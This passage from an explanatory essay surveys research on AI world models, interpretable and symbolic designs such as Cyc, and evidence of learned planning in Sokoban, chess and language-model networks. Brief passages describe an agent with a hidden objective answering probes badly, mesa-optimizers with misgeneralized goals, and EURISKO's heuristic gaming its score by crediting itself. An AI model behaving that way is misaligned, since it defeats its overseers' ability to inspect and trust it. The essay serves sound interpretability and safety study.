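The proof also shows how to extract the model. Suppose each grasp succeeds with probability 0.7, and the robot's goal is either to turn left and then get at most *k* successes in ten attempts, or to turn right and then get more than *k*. The robot can't influence the number of successes, so its first turn depends on which result is more likely.

At *k* = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so a perfect agent turns right. At *k* = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it turns left. The algorithm takes the value of *k* at which the choice switches (7), subtracts a half and divides by the number of attempts (10), which gives an estimate of 0.65. More attempts give a finer estimate. Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for acting in the right state and one for the outcome, and the opening turn adds another, so a goal with ten attempts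 has depth 21.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the worse option at *k* = 6 and *k* = 7 falls more than 10% short of the better one. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate from 0.55 to 0.75. The proof only requires the agent to be competent at a small family of either-or goals for each probability.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, and gave the algorithm access only to the agents' choices. With queries of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the most experienced agents' error only to 0.031, which suggests that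 the remaining error came mainly from what the agents hadn't learned.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's premise, but the method still worked well on average. However, these agents were built to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can recover a model that is known to be there, not whether an ordinary network trained only to act develops one.

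The method needs no access to weights and gives its results in terms of states that the questioner has defined, so people can understand what an opaque agent knows, though not how it computes. The method is hard to scale because it requires so many queries. Even the small test environment has 2,000 probabilities to estimate, each requiring several queries, and a home has no finite list of states. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

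The method also takes the agent's goal as given. If the agent's internal search served some other objective, the agent might refuse the queries or answer them badly, which would make the estimates unreliable. It might also answer them well without revealing anything about that objective.

### Information without search

The proof doesn't refer to weights, modules or training, so the theorem holds for any architecture. A household robot can satisfy it with an accurate, labelled world model. A single network that turns images into motor commands would have to hold the same information somewhere in its weights. Richens and colleagues take this as a reason to build explicit world models, since a general agent has to learn one anyway. The theorem is mildly encouraging for transparent outer architectures, because nothing in it suggests that a second, hidden model will form beside the labelled one.

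The theorem also concerns the information a policy contains, regardless of the mechanism that produces it. For example, the probabilities could be recovered from a vast table that lists the right action for every goal and history, yet an agent using that table would look up each action without comparing alternatives. Richens and colleagues say themselves that they prove the policy encodes a world model and do not claim that the agent plans with it.

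A real agent couldn't store such a table for all goals. Cifuentes (2026) calculates in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent competent at all of them would need some compact procedure, and a natural candidate is to estimate the probability of each option and choose the more likely one. But this is the same compression argument made for learned search, and it leaves the same doubt about what gradient descent would build.

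The theorem does not cover agents that only have to look one step ahead. Richens and colleagues call an agent *myopic* if it is optimal for goals that its first action must achieve immediately, but not necessarily for longer ones. They proved that nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices. To be optimal, it only has to know which action is best for each immediate goal. For example, if all actions in a state have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whether the probability of a given outcome is 0.01 or 0.99.

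### Random, partly blind and uneven agents

The original theorem assumes that the agent never randomizes and always sees the full state. Cifuentes removed both assumptions. For agents that randomize, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to answer every either-or query achieves at least half the best possible success rate and reveals nothing. The error bound is also looser. With *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and a depth of 101, it is 0.12, compared with 0.07 for agents that don't randomize.

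Cifuentes also found a simpler set of queries that works for non-random agents. Each query offers only two sequences, such as three successes in a row and five failures in a row. The error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

Cifuentes points out that the extension to partly hidden environments holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, and nothing penalizes slowness, so a blind agent can choose its first action and then move at random until it has made enough attempts. It needs only the right probability for that first choice, and it may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

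*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers agents that can observe only part of their environment. If two histories lead to clearly different predictions about future observations, an agent that does well on tests of the difference must keep the two apart in memory. For example, a robot that reliably finds cups must remember that it saw somebody put one in a cupboard, even once the door is closed. Nayebi also proved that tasks which divide into separate blocks favour a matching division in the information the agent keeps. These results apply only to distinctions that the tasks test, so a robot doesn't need a model of children if its chores never depend on what children do.

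For fully visible environments, Nayebi replaced the limit on every goal's shortfall with a limit on the average shortfall, which is easier to measure. With this change, lengthening the goals no longer drives the error to zero. An average shortfall of 0.1 allows an average error of about 0.1 however many attempts the goals involve, because an agent can perform excellently in most of the environment while having learned nothing about a small part of it.

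Real agents are likely to be uneven in this way. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a less than optimal agent that never randomizes and chooses based only on the current state and goal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 at some depth. Small shortfalls can compound. For example, an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on one step achieves only 37% of the best possible rate over 100 independent repetitions. So it isn't safe to assume a fixed failure rate and then raise *n* until the model is as accurate as you like.

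Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. In one comparison at *n* = 100, their bound on the error was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original theorem. They then tested the method in a maze with 625 positions. The agent took nearly optimal routes to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but it wandered and often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification.

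Their certificate requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it is better suited to audits in a simulator than to discovery in an unknown home. Lu and colleagues also proved that, where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour looks competent. A model inferred from behaviour alone may therefore be wrong wherever nobody has independently checked the agent's skill.

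## Would rules, probabilities or code be easier to read than network weights?

Legg's lower bound on complexity holds whatever form a predictor's program takes, but some forms may be easier to read than others. Most programmers would rather inspect a thousand lines of commented code than a thousand network weights.

In a 2022 tweet, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained about AI systems made of billions of inscrutable floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals. He seemed to imply that developers could have used something more readable. Critics replied that any system with the same abilities would be about as hard to read, because most of the difficulty comes from the world the system has to model.

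The tweet didn't describe an alternative, so readers had to guess. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth pictured a clean functional program with careful comments explaining its starting assumptions and decision rules. Other readers imagined a system more like the household robot, in which one module forms beliefs in a known format, another proposes actions, and a written score ranks them.

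MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) quotes an earlier comparison by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought an auditor would have a better chance of explaining a program's judgments if the program had learned a decision tree or a Bayesian network instead of a complicated neural network. A decision tree is a branching series of questions. A Bayesian network is a graph whose arrows show which variables directly influence which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. If a bank's program kept turning down black applicants, an auditor might notice that the tree uses their addresses.

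But MIRI added that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept isn't necessarily clearer than a large neural network. It also asked whether logical rules, which might be more transparent than a Bayesian network at a size of 200, would still be more transparent at a size of 100,000.

### What the labels contribute

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argued that such graphs look readable mainly because somebody has labelled them. A textbook example has five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The graph stands for this formula:

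P(season, sprinkler, rain, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | sprinkler, rain) × P(slippery | wet)

With four seasons and yes-or-no values for everything else, the model needs only 17 numbers, and anyone can follow it. But replacing the five variable names with random strings wouldn't change any of the calculations. The same graph could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

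A variable's label can be wrong without affecting how the program runs. Suppose the value of "rain" comes from a sensor in the gutter. Melting snow also sets off the sensor, so the variable really means "water in the gutter", and the program will report rain on sunny days when snow is melting. To find the error, somebody has to compare the variable with the weather. Finding out whether a neuron responds to trees requires the same kind of comparison. Wentworth regards this matching of internal variables to things in the world as the whole task of interpretability.

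This also limits what an auditor can learn by asking questions. MIRI suggested that one can at least ask a Bayesian network what it "believes about X", but a commenter on *Transparency in safety-critical systems* pointed out that this works only if the network has a node for exactly what we mean by X.

However, the title of Wentworth's essay is stronger than its argument. When people build a model by hand, they also decide how each variable gets its value, so they know what it is supposed to mean and where to look if it goes wrong. Wentworth replied to this objection that variables in large hand-written programs also stop matching their names, but agreed that the problem is much worse in a system of the same size whose structure was generated by a machine. A person who knows what "rain" measures can also follow its influence through all 17 numbers, which isn't possible in a network with millions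 of weights.

### Black tires and 175 billion arrows

In the discussion of *Glass box learners want to be black box*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether Yudkowsky's preferred program would contain the fact that tires are usually black. If programmers had to write in every such fact, along with complications such as tires of other colors and black tires covered in mud, the code would become enormous and inscrutable. If the program learned the facts instead, its learning algorithm might well be short and readable, but so was the learning algorithm of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights.

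Byrnes also doubted that a different format would help at that scale. In a causal graph with 175 billion arrows between unlabelled nodes, each entry would record that one numbered node influences another with a strength of, say, 0.034. A moderately smaller model would have the same problem, while one with only 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine for each of the about 20,000 words an average adult knows. Those few numbers would have to cover everything a person knows about the thing the word names.

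*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (1a3orn, 2023) went further and suggested that matrices might be the most readable option. Every known generally intelligent system consists of a huge number of simple connected units. A digital network is much easier to study than a brain, because it computes in synchronized steps and anyone with the file can copy it or look up the strength of a connection. Researchers had already found neurons that responded to Pokémon or to Catholicism, and had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. 1a3orn conceded that most of the weights in a model like GPT-4 remained unexplained, but expected that any other kind of model that predicted text as well would also be very hard to understand at first.

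That prediction is plausible, but it concerns how hard the work would be at the start. 1a3orn compared the weights with Tycho Brahe's tables of astronomical observations, which looked hopeless to interpret until Johannes Kepler found three short laws of planetary motion behind them. Nobody knows how much of the information in a language model would reduce to anything so compact, and facts such as the colour of tires seem unlikely to.

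Wyeth expects even a short learning algorithm to end up complicated, and says its original simplicity may then provide no extra safety. A simple algorithm also doesn't necessarily make it easier to determine what the finished system optimizes. For example, a transformer's training objective can be written in one line, as a penalty for giving a low probability to the word that actually comes next, but knowing this objective isn't enough to determine what the trained transformer optimizes. Wyeth still expects a deeper theory of intelligence to make systems somewhat more elegant and possibly much safer, partly because designers could choose the objective more wisely.

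### Where structure does help

Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that meet a specification, objected that existing alternatives to deep learning are often easier to read. Osbert Bastani and colleagues have trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that choose actions. Brenden Lake and colleagues built a model that represents a handwritten character as a small program of pen strokes. People have also written some very large models by hand, such as game engines that simulate physical objects and simulators that track the spread of epidemics between cities. No one understands all of a game engine's code, but a programmer who wants to know why a ball bounced too high can usually find the part responsible.

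These examples show that the format sometimes matters, but it is less clear how far they generalize. If a decision tree imitated a large language model, you could trace any one answer back through its branches, but you still might not be able to predict its answer to a new question without running it. The tree would also feed each word back into itself before choosing the next, so a single essay would involve thousands of such traces.

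Byrnes, reviewing Wentworth's essay, put the disagreement in terms of size. If a problem takes 5,000 parameters with deep learning and 5 with a probabilistic program, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If it takes a quadrillion and a trillion, the program is still a thousand times smaller, but neither is readable. At one parameter per second, a person could read 5,000 in under an hour and a half, but a trillion would take almost 32,000 years.

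Another commenter on the essay doubted that a probabilistic program would usually need so many fewer parameters than a neural network. The commenter argued that a flexible program should need about as many, unless people understand the process being modeled well enough to constrain the program tightly, as in a physics experiment, or the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn.

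People can learn about a system without reading every parameter, and software security offers a reason to care about form even when the system is enormous. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt, but a programmer can easily write one that certainly will, for example by allowing only loops with a fixed number of rounds. People who need a guarantee therefore do better to restrict how they build a program than to build it freely and inspect it afterwards.

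A common security flaw, for instance, lets text typed by a user run as a command. According to a commenter on *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, users of the programming language Haskell have repeatedly solved a problem of this kind by having its type system track which text is safe to insert. The compiler enforces the restriction in a program of any length, so nobody has to check every line.

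A comparable restriction on learning would have to guarantee a property of every system the training could produce. Such a guarantee would answer the critics better than any example of a readable small model, because it wouldn't require people to understand the finished system. Its weakness is that someone has to state the property exactly. Halting and the separation of text from commands are properties of programs, but keeping a child safe depends on the child, the kitchen and what the robot does next. MIRI quotes John Fox's 1993 warning that a formal guarantee is only as good as its author's ability to anticipate the hazards.

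### Readable goals with unreadable facts

Many people in this debate would accept an unreadable world model if the goals and the decision procedure were plain. The idea goes back to theoretical models such as AIXI, an idealized agent that separates predicting the world from choosing actions. In a simplified form, the agent picks the action *a* that maximizes

Σ<sub>s</sub> *P̂*(*s* | *a*) *U*(*s*)

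Here *P̂*(*s* | *a*) is the learned probability that action *a* leads to outcome *s*, and *U*(*s*) is a score that people have written. *P̂* contains all the facts about tires and can be arbitrarily complicated, but the rest fits on one line.

Large language models don't have this form, because their knowledge and their decision-making share the same weights, and nobody knows how to separate them. The household robot comes much closer, because its planner and score are separate from its world model and people can read both the planner and the score.

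Even with this separation, an agent with a plain goal can behave strangely if it has strange beliefs. Suppose *U* counts paperclips, and an ordinary plan would certainly make 1,000 of them. The learned model also gives a 1% chance that the agent lives in a simulation whose operators will make a million real paperclips if it spins in a circle. Spinning then has an expected score of at least 10,000, so the agent spins, even though *U* contains nothing about simulations.

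Plain decision rules can block some failures of this type. A reply to *Glass box learners want to be black box* gives the example of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. Here, if *U* were capped at 5,000 paperclips, the simulation would add at most 50 to the expected score of spinning, and the agent would make its 1,000 paperclips. But the same commenter added that safety requires blocking every failure, and that understanding a design well often just means knowing how it will kill you.

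A more basic difficulty is that the learned world model supplies the description of the outcome that *U* takes as input. A programmer can write "score 1 if the floor is clean", but the model may describe the room as a list of a thousand unlabelled numbers. Something has to determine which lists count as a clean floor.

Meta's robots already show this dependence. Programmers chose the distance that the planner minimizes, but the perception network determines which scenes are close together. If the network encoded a full cup and an empty one almost identically, spilling the coffee would barely change the distance, so minimizing it would do little to prevent spills.

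The model might have no concept that corresponds to what people care about, or it might have one that is slightly off, which is dangerous when combined with search. Suppose a learned measure of cleanliness is badly wrong for only one plan in a thousand. A planner that compares 10,000 plans will encounter about ten of these errors. If even one of them makes a dirty room look spotless, that plan may get the highest score, and the planner will choose it. This can happen even if the measure is accurate on average, because the planner selects the plan with the highest score.

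One proposed way around the problem is to give the agent a goal of corrigibility instead of a complete account of human values, so that people could correct its other mistakes. But the designers would still have to find the concept of corrigibility in the learned model, or define it in terms the model can use, and that may be harder than finding the concept of "clean".

### Cyc

The alternative is for people to write the concepts themselves. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat spent four decades on the largest attempt to do so. Before that, he built EURISKO, a program that wrote and revised its own heuristics in a symbolic language and gave each a numerical worth of up to 999. One new heuristic soon scored close to the maximum. Lenat's team examined it but couldn't at first see what made it so good. They then watched it run and found that whenever another part of the program made a valuable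 conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. It had earned its worth in a way nobody intended, even though its code was readable and the team had designed the scoring system.

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical statements that a computer could reason with. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) illustrates the method with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. To find out whether the person is smiling, the system assumes they are not, then combines statements such as "people love their children", "a first step is a significant accomplishment" and "when something makes you happy, you smile" until it reaches a contradiction. The chain of steps is the explanation, and Cyc records the source of every statement in it.

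Most of these statements hold only by default. For example, someone can love a child and not smile. Cyc's arguments often take a hundred steps, and small doubts compound along the way, so an argument can be readable and still wrong.

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that a hundred person-years of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten axioms. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the eventual size at about 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million, or roughly $7 per assertion. Lenat expected that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn by reading and by running its own experiments, but Liu concludes that this never happened.

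Good structure greatly reduced the number of rules that Cyc's staff had to write. Cyc would have needed about a hundred million rules to state separately that no moose is a mouse, and likewise for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Its staff instead entered the biological classification and a single rule, by which the system assumes that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Byrnes's worry about tires therefore doesn't apply to every fact. But somebody has to notice each useful generalization, and many facts have exceptions that no general rule predicts.

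The logic itself was also far too slow. Cyc's programmers added specialized reasoners, each with its own way of representing knowledge, and by 2023 they had more than 1,100. One stores the consequences of chained relations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following dozens of links from place to place. The general theorem prover, which could in principle work on any statement, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Lenat and Marcus report that the team quietly turned it off around 2013, and that the only effect was to make Cyc slightly faster.

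The statements a person reads in Cyc are in a clean logical language, but a large collection of special-purpose code does the reasoning. An auditor can still check any argument Cyc produces, but it is harder to explain why an argument is missing, because Cyc interrupts reasoners that take too long and stops searching when its resources run out. If Cyc finds no reason to think an action dangerous, there may be no such reason, or the search may have stopped too soon.

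The code also became hard for its own staff to follow. A former employee who posts as catpolice described spending entire days scrolling through duplicate versions of whole systems, written 20 years apart, with no sign of which ones still worked. This is one person's account of an unusually secretive company, but it fits the critics' point that a large system can become opaque even when people have written every line.

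Cyc is still in use, and its developer, Cycorp, sells products for running hospitals and supply chains. Cyc is a strong example of a system that can explain individual answers while holding tens of millions of statements. It never came close to a large language model in breadth, but a single project may have failed for reasons specific to it, so Cyc doesn't show whether a readable system could match a large language model.

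Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two approaches. Their system would doubt a language model's claim if no logical argument supported it, and would doubt a logical conclusion if hardly anything like it appeared in human writing. They also acknowledged that language may be unable to express some kinds of knowledge, such as what a cat looks like. Cyc has a symbol for smiling and rules about when people smile, but a robot that used those rules would still need a trained network to recognize a smile.

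## Does learned search appear in real networks, and does built-in search prevent it?

A designer who wants to keep hidden search out of a system's trained networks could try writing the search by hand. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that if a system already has a strong hand-written search, and the network only supplies the scores, learning a second search inside the network would improve performance less. Their example was the tree search in game-playing programs. They did not test this hypothesis.

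A search written by engineers could also make the objective easier to control. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and a reward for light. A network whose internal search aims at button presses behaves exactly like one whose search aims at light, so training based only on behaviour can't favour either. Engineers could instead train a network to predict the reward and pass its predictions to a search they wrote. A network that predicted the reward as soon as somebody pressed the button would be wrong for ten seconds, and training would correct it.

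This remedy is only partial because, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, a learned objective that fits all the training data can still be wrong elsewhere. If the lamp also warmed the room in every training example, a network that predicted reward from warmth would make no errors in training. In a room with a heater, the written search might turn on the heater and leave the lamp off.

Testing the hypothesis requires knowing whether networks develop search on their own, and whether building search into the system prevents this. Look-ahead is easier to demonstrate than search, because a network that uses information about a later move is looking ahead, but it is searching only if it also compares alternatives. Even if a network does search, the objective of that search may be the one people intended.

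### Sokoban: planning without a planner

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without being given a planner or a model of how boxes move. The network, a DRC, has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. It runs through all three layers three times before each move.

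Bush and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

As the network computed, it extended the routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, much as in a bidirectional search. In some levels, it replaced a short route that turned out to be blocked with a longer one. These observations came from individual examples, but a broader test supports them. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation, the decoded plans predicted the agent's later actions more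 accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well.

The plans also control behaviour. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, then added the probes' direction signals to the network's internal state to steer the agent onto the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of trials and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Random signals of similar strength succeeded in at most 34% of trials.

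Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of another DRC network. Its three layers hold 96 maps of the board, called channels. In 59 of them, high values mark the squares from which a box or the agent will move, and the direction it will take. The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. It starts short path segments next to the boxes and the targets.
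2. Small sets of weights, which the network applies at every square, extend these segments step by step from both ends.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a segment and erase it, which lets another path take its place.
4. Where two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one suppressed the other within about two moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections behind this suppression, both routes stayed active. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, had the same kinds of path-extending and suppressing weights.

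This is search, since the network generates alternative paths and follows one based on their strengths. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer with its own learned values. The training reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but the strength of a path in the network doesn't depend on its length. The network usually picks the shorter path because it tends to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network choose the longer of two paths.

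In a narrow sense, then, the network has a search with its own objective. Taufeeque and colleagues note that the difference between this objective and the intended goal is harmless, and the search still serves that goal, which is to get boxes onto targets. It is also debatable whether path strength is an objective or just part of the mechanism that builds a path. The result is good evidence that the network learned to search, but weak evidence that it learned a goal that conflicts with the designers' goal.

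The network's design probably helped it learn to plan. It stores numbers for every square, which can represent a route, and it repeats its computation, which gives it time to extend the route. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more conventional network, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

The search was also fairly readable. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, but they understood the rest well enough to get the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level. They did this by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

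### Language models

Language models have no written planner either. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet some choices depend on words that come later. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested this with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it.

The study counts a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. It tested five open Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When choosing between "a" and "an", the two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

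Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features (patterns of internal activity) that represented the upcoming noun. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often got the article wrong. These smaller models therefore had the beginnings of the same mechanism. The features had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", which the models could get right by default.

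Rhyming couplets require longer plans. Researchers had earlier found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku could select "rabbit" as a rhyme and then write a line that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found much less of this in Qwen-3. When they changed the largest model's representation of the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, it switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did.

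Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the point in the text where a model writing a couplet stores its rhyme. They tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. Five attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, accounted for about 90% of that effect.

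In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect. Both models kept relying on the last word of the first line, even though the probe could read the rhyme at the line break. A successful probe is not enough to show that a model uses a plan. The Sokoban results are more convincing because Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. also changed the agent's plans and observed what it did.

These language models look ahead, but usually not far. Neither study tested whether a model compares several possible nouns or rhymes before choosing one, as search would require. Taufeeque and colleagues mention that other researchers worked out how a small transformer finds paths in binary trees. But each node in a tree has only one parent, so a network can find a path by working back from the goal, without comparing alternatives.

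Larger models, or models with different training, may plan more. During pretraining, a model always continues from the correct text. If it wrongly predicts "a", it still receives "an" as input before predicting "accountant", so the mistake has little effect on its later predictions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

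### Chess: a network inside a search

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, and it normally uses that network inside a hand-written tree search. The network's policy output suggests which moves to explore, and its value output estimates who will win from each position the search reaches. The search visits promising moves more often, then plays the move with the most visits. If a hand-written search removed all the benefit of learned look-ahead, you would expect the network to make only quick judgments about the current position, without looking ahead.

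In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested a chess network without its tree search. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

The main method was activation patching. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and then on a slightly altered board, chosen so that the alteration changed this network's answer but had little effect on the weaker version. They then copied the internal numbers for one square from the second run into the first and measured how much less likely the correct first move became. In the example, h4 matters only because of what White will do there later, so there would be no special reason to expect a network that ignored later moves to depend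 on it.

In the tenth layer, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also patched the most influential square in each puzzle other than the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves. This reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

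One attention head often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Removing that single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads followed the way a particular piece, such as the rook, moves. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for one type of piece from using information about that piece's future square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

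Together, these results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in difficult tactical positions. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary play, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead. The researchers followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares lines, so they don't claim to have found search.

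*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to later moves and alternative lines. The network carried some information about the fifth move and a little about the seventh. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found also carried information back from the fifth move, so the network seems to reuse the same mechanism at different depths. But the mechanism is not fully general, since the head mattered most when the opponent immediately captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other kinds of puzzles.

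Cruz also studied 609 positions with two good first moves that the network considered about equally likely. Disturbing the destination of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. A search that compared the two lines would produce this result, but so would two learned tactical patterns that each raised the score of their own first move. Disrupting one pattern would make the other move more likely because the move probabilities must add up to 1. Cruz acknowledges that the tests can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The evidence for search in Leela's network is therefore suggestive, and weaker than in Sokoban.

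### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

Look-ahead doesn't always determine which move Leela's network chooses. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results in these puzzles, which means the look-ahead was still working.

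The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network replaced the winning move with a quiet, safer-looking one in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the network's internal state shortly before the final layer so that it put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats. This recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

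Nobody chose this excessive caution, and the training objective didn't require it. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training procedure's tree search on these puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network probably learned caution because it works well in most training positions, then carried it over to the rare ones where it doesn't.

This caution seems to be a heuristic rather than the objective of a hidden search. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move the network chose, so a search that chose by that score would have played the winning move. An unwanted preference can therefore come from heuristics even in a network that looks ahead, and an auditor who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move.

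Given enough time, the engine's built-in search often finds the winning moves again, but it has to search more than it would if it took its suggestions from the second-to-last layer.

### What a written search teaches the network

Leela's network looks ahead even though it normally works inside a search, so a written search does not prevent learned look-ahead. One likely reason is the way developers train the network. For each position in the training games, its policy has to predict how the tree search divided its visits among the moves. Training minimizes

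−Σ<sub>a</sub> *π*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*)

where *π*(*a*) is the share of visits that the search gave to move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for that move.

Suppose the search finds a checkmate after a knight sacrifice and gives 90% of its visits to the sacrifice and 10% to a quiet move. A network that judges the position by its appearance might give the sacrifice 5% and the quiet move 95%, for a penalty of 2.70. A network that anticipated the checkmate and matched the search exactly would have a penalty of 0.33. Training therefore rewards the network for reaching the search's conclusion before the search has run. Heuristics that predict the same conclusion would do equally well, so the network doesn't have to copy the search's method.

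A hand-written search can make look-ahead inside the network less useful during play, because it compensates for what the network misses, but during training its results reward the network for looking ahead. In the proposal of Hubinger and colleagues, the learned part supplies only the objective, whereas Leela's network also has to suggest moves.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search's skill a network can absorb in this way. They trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, for 15.3 billion pairs of positions and moves. The program that plays chess still uses a written search, but only one move deep. It runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

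The largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorized the answers. In a tournament between programs, it scored 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the evaluations. Leela's network scored 2292 without tree search and 2858 with a small amount of it. What these networks have learned doesn't fully replace built-in search.

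Among smaller transformers with equal numbers of parameters, the share of puzzles solved rose from 54.7% with 2 layers to 81.3% with 16, but 32 layers brought no further gain. Extra layers give a network room for more steps of calculation, but also for more elaborate heuristics. Ruoss and colleagues did not examine the inside of their networks, so their results don't show whether the networks used look-ahead or heuristics.

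The most direct test of the 2019 hypothesis would use a network that works inside a strong hand-written search but doesn't learn from the search's results, and no such network has been studied so far.

| Network | Written search during use | What training rewards | Finding inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
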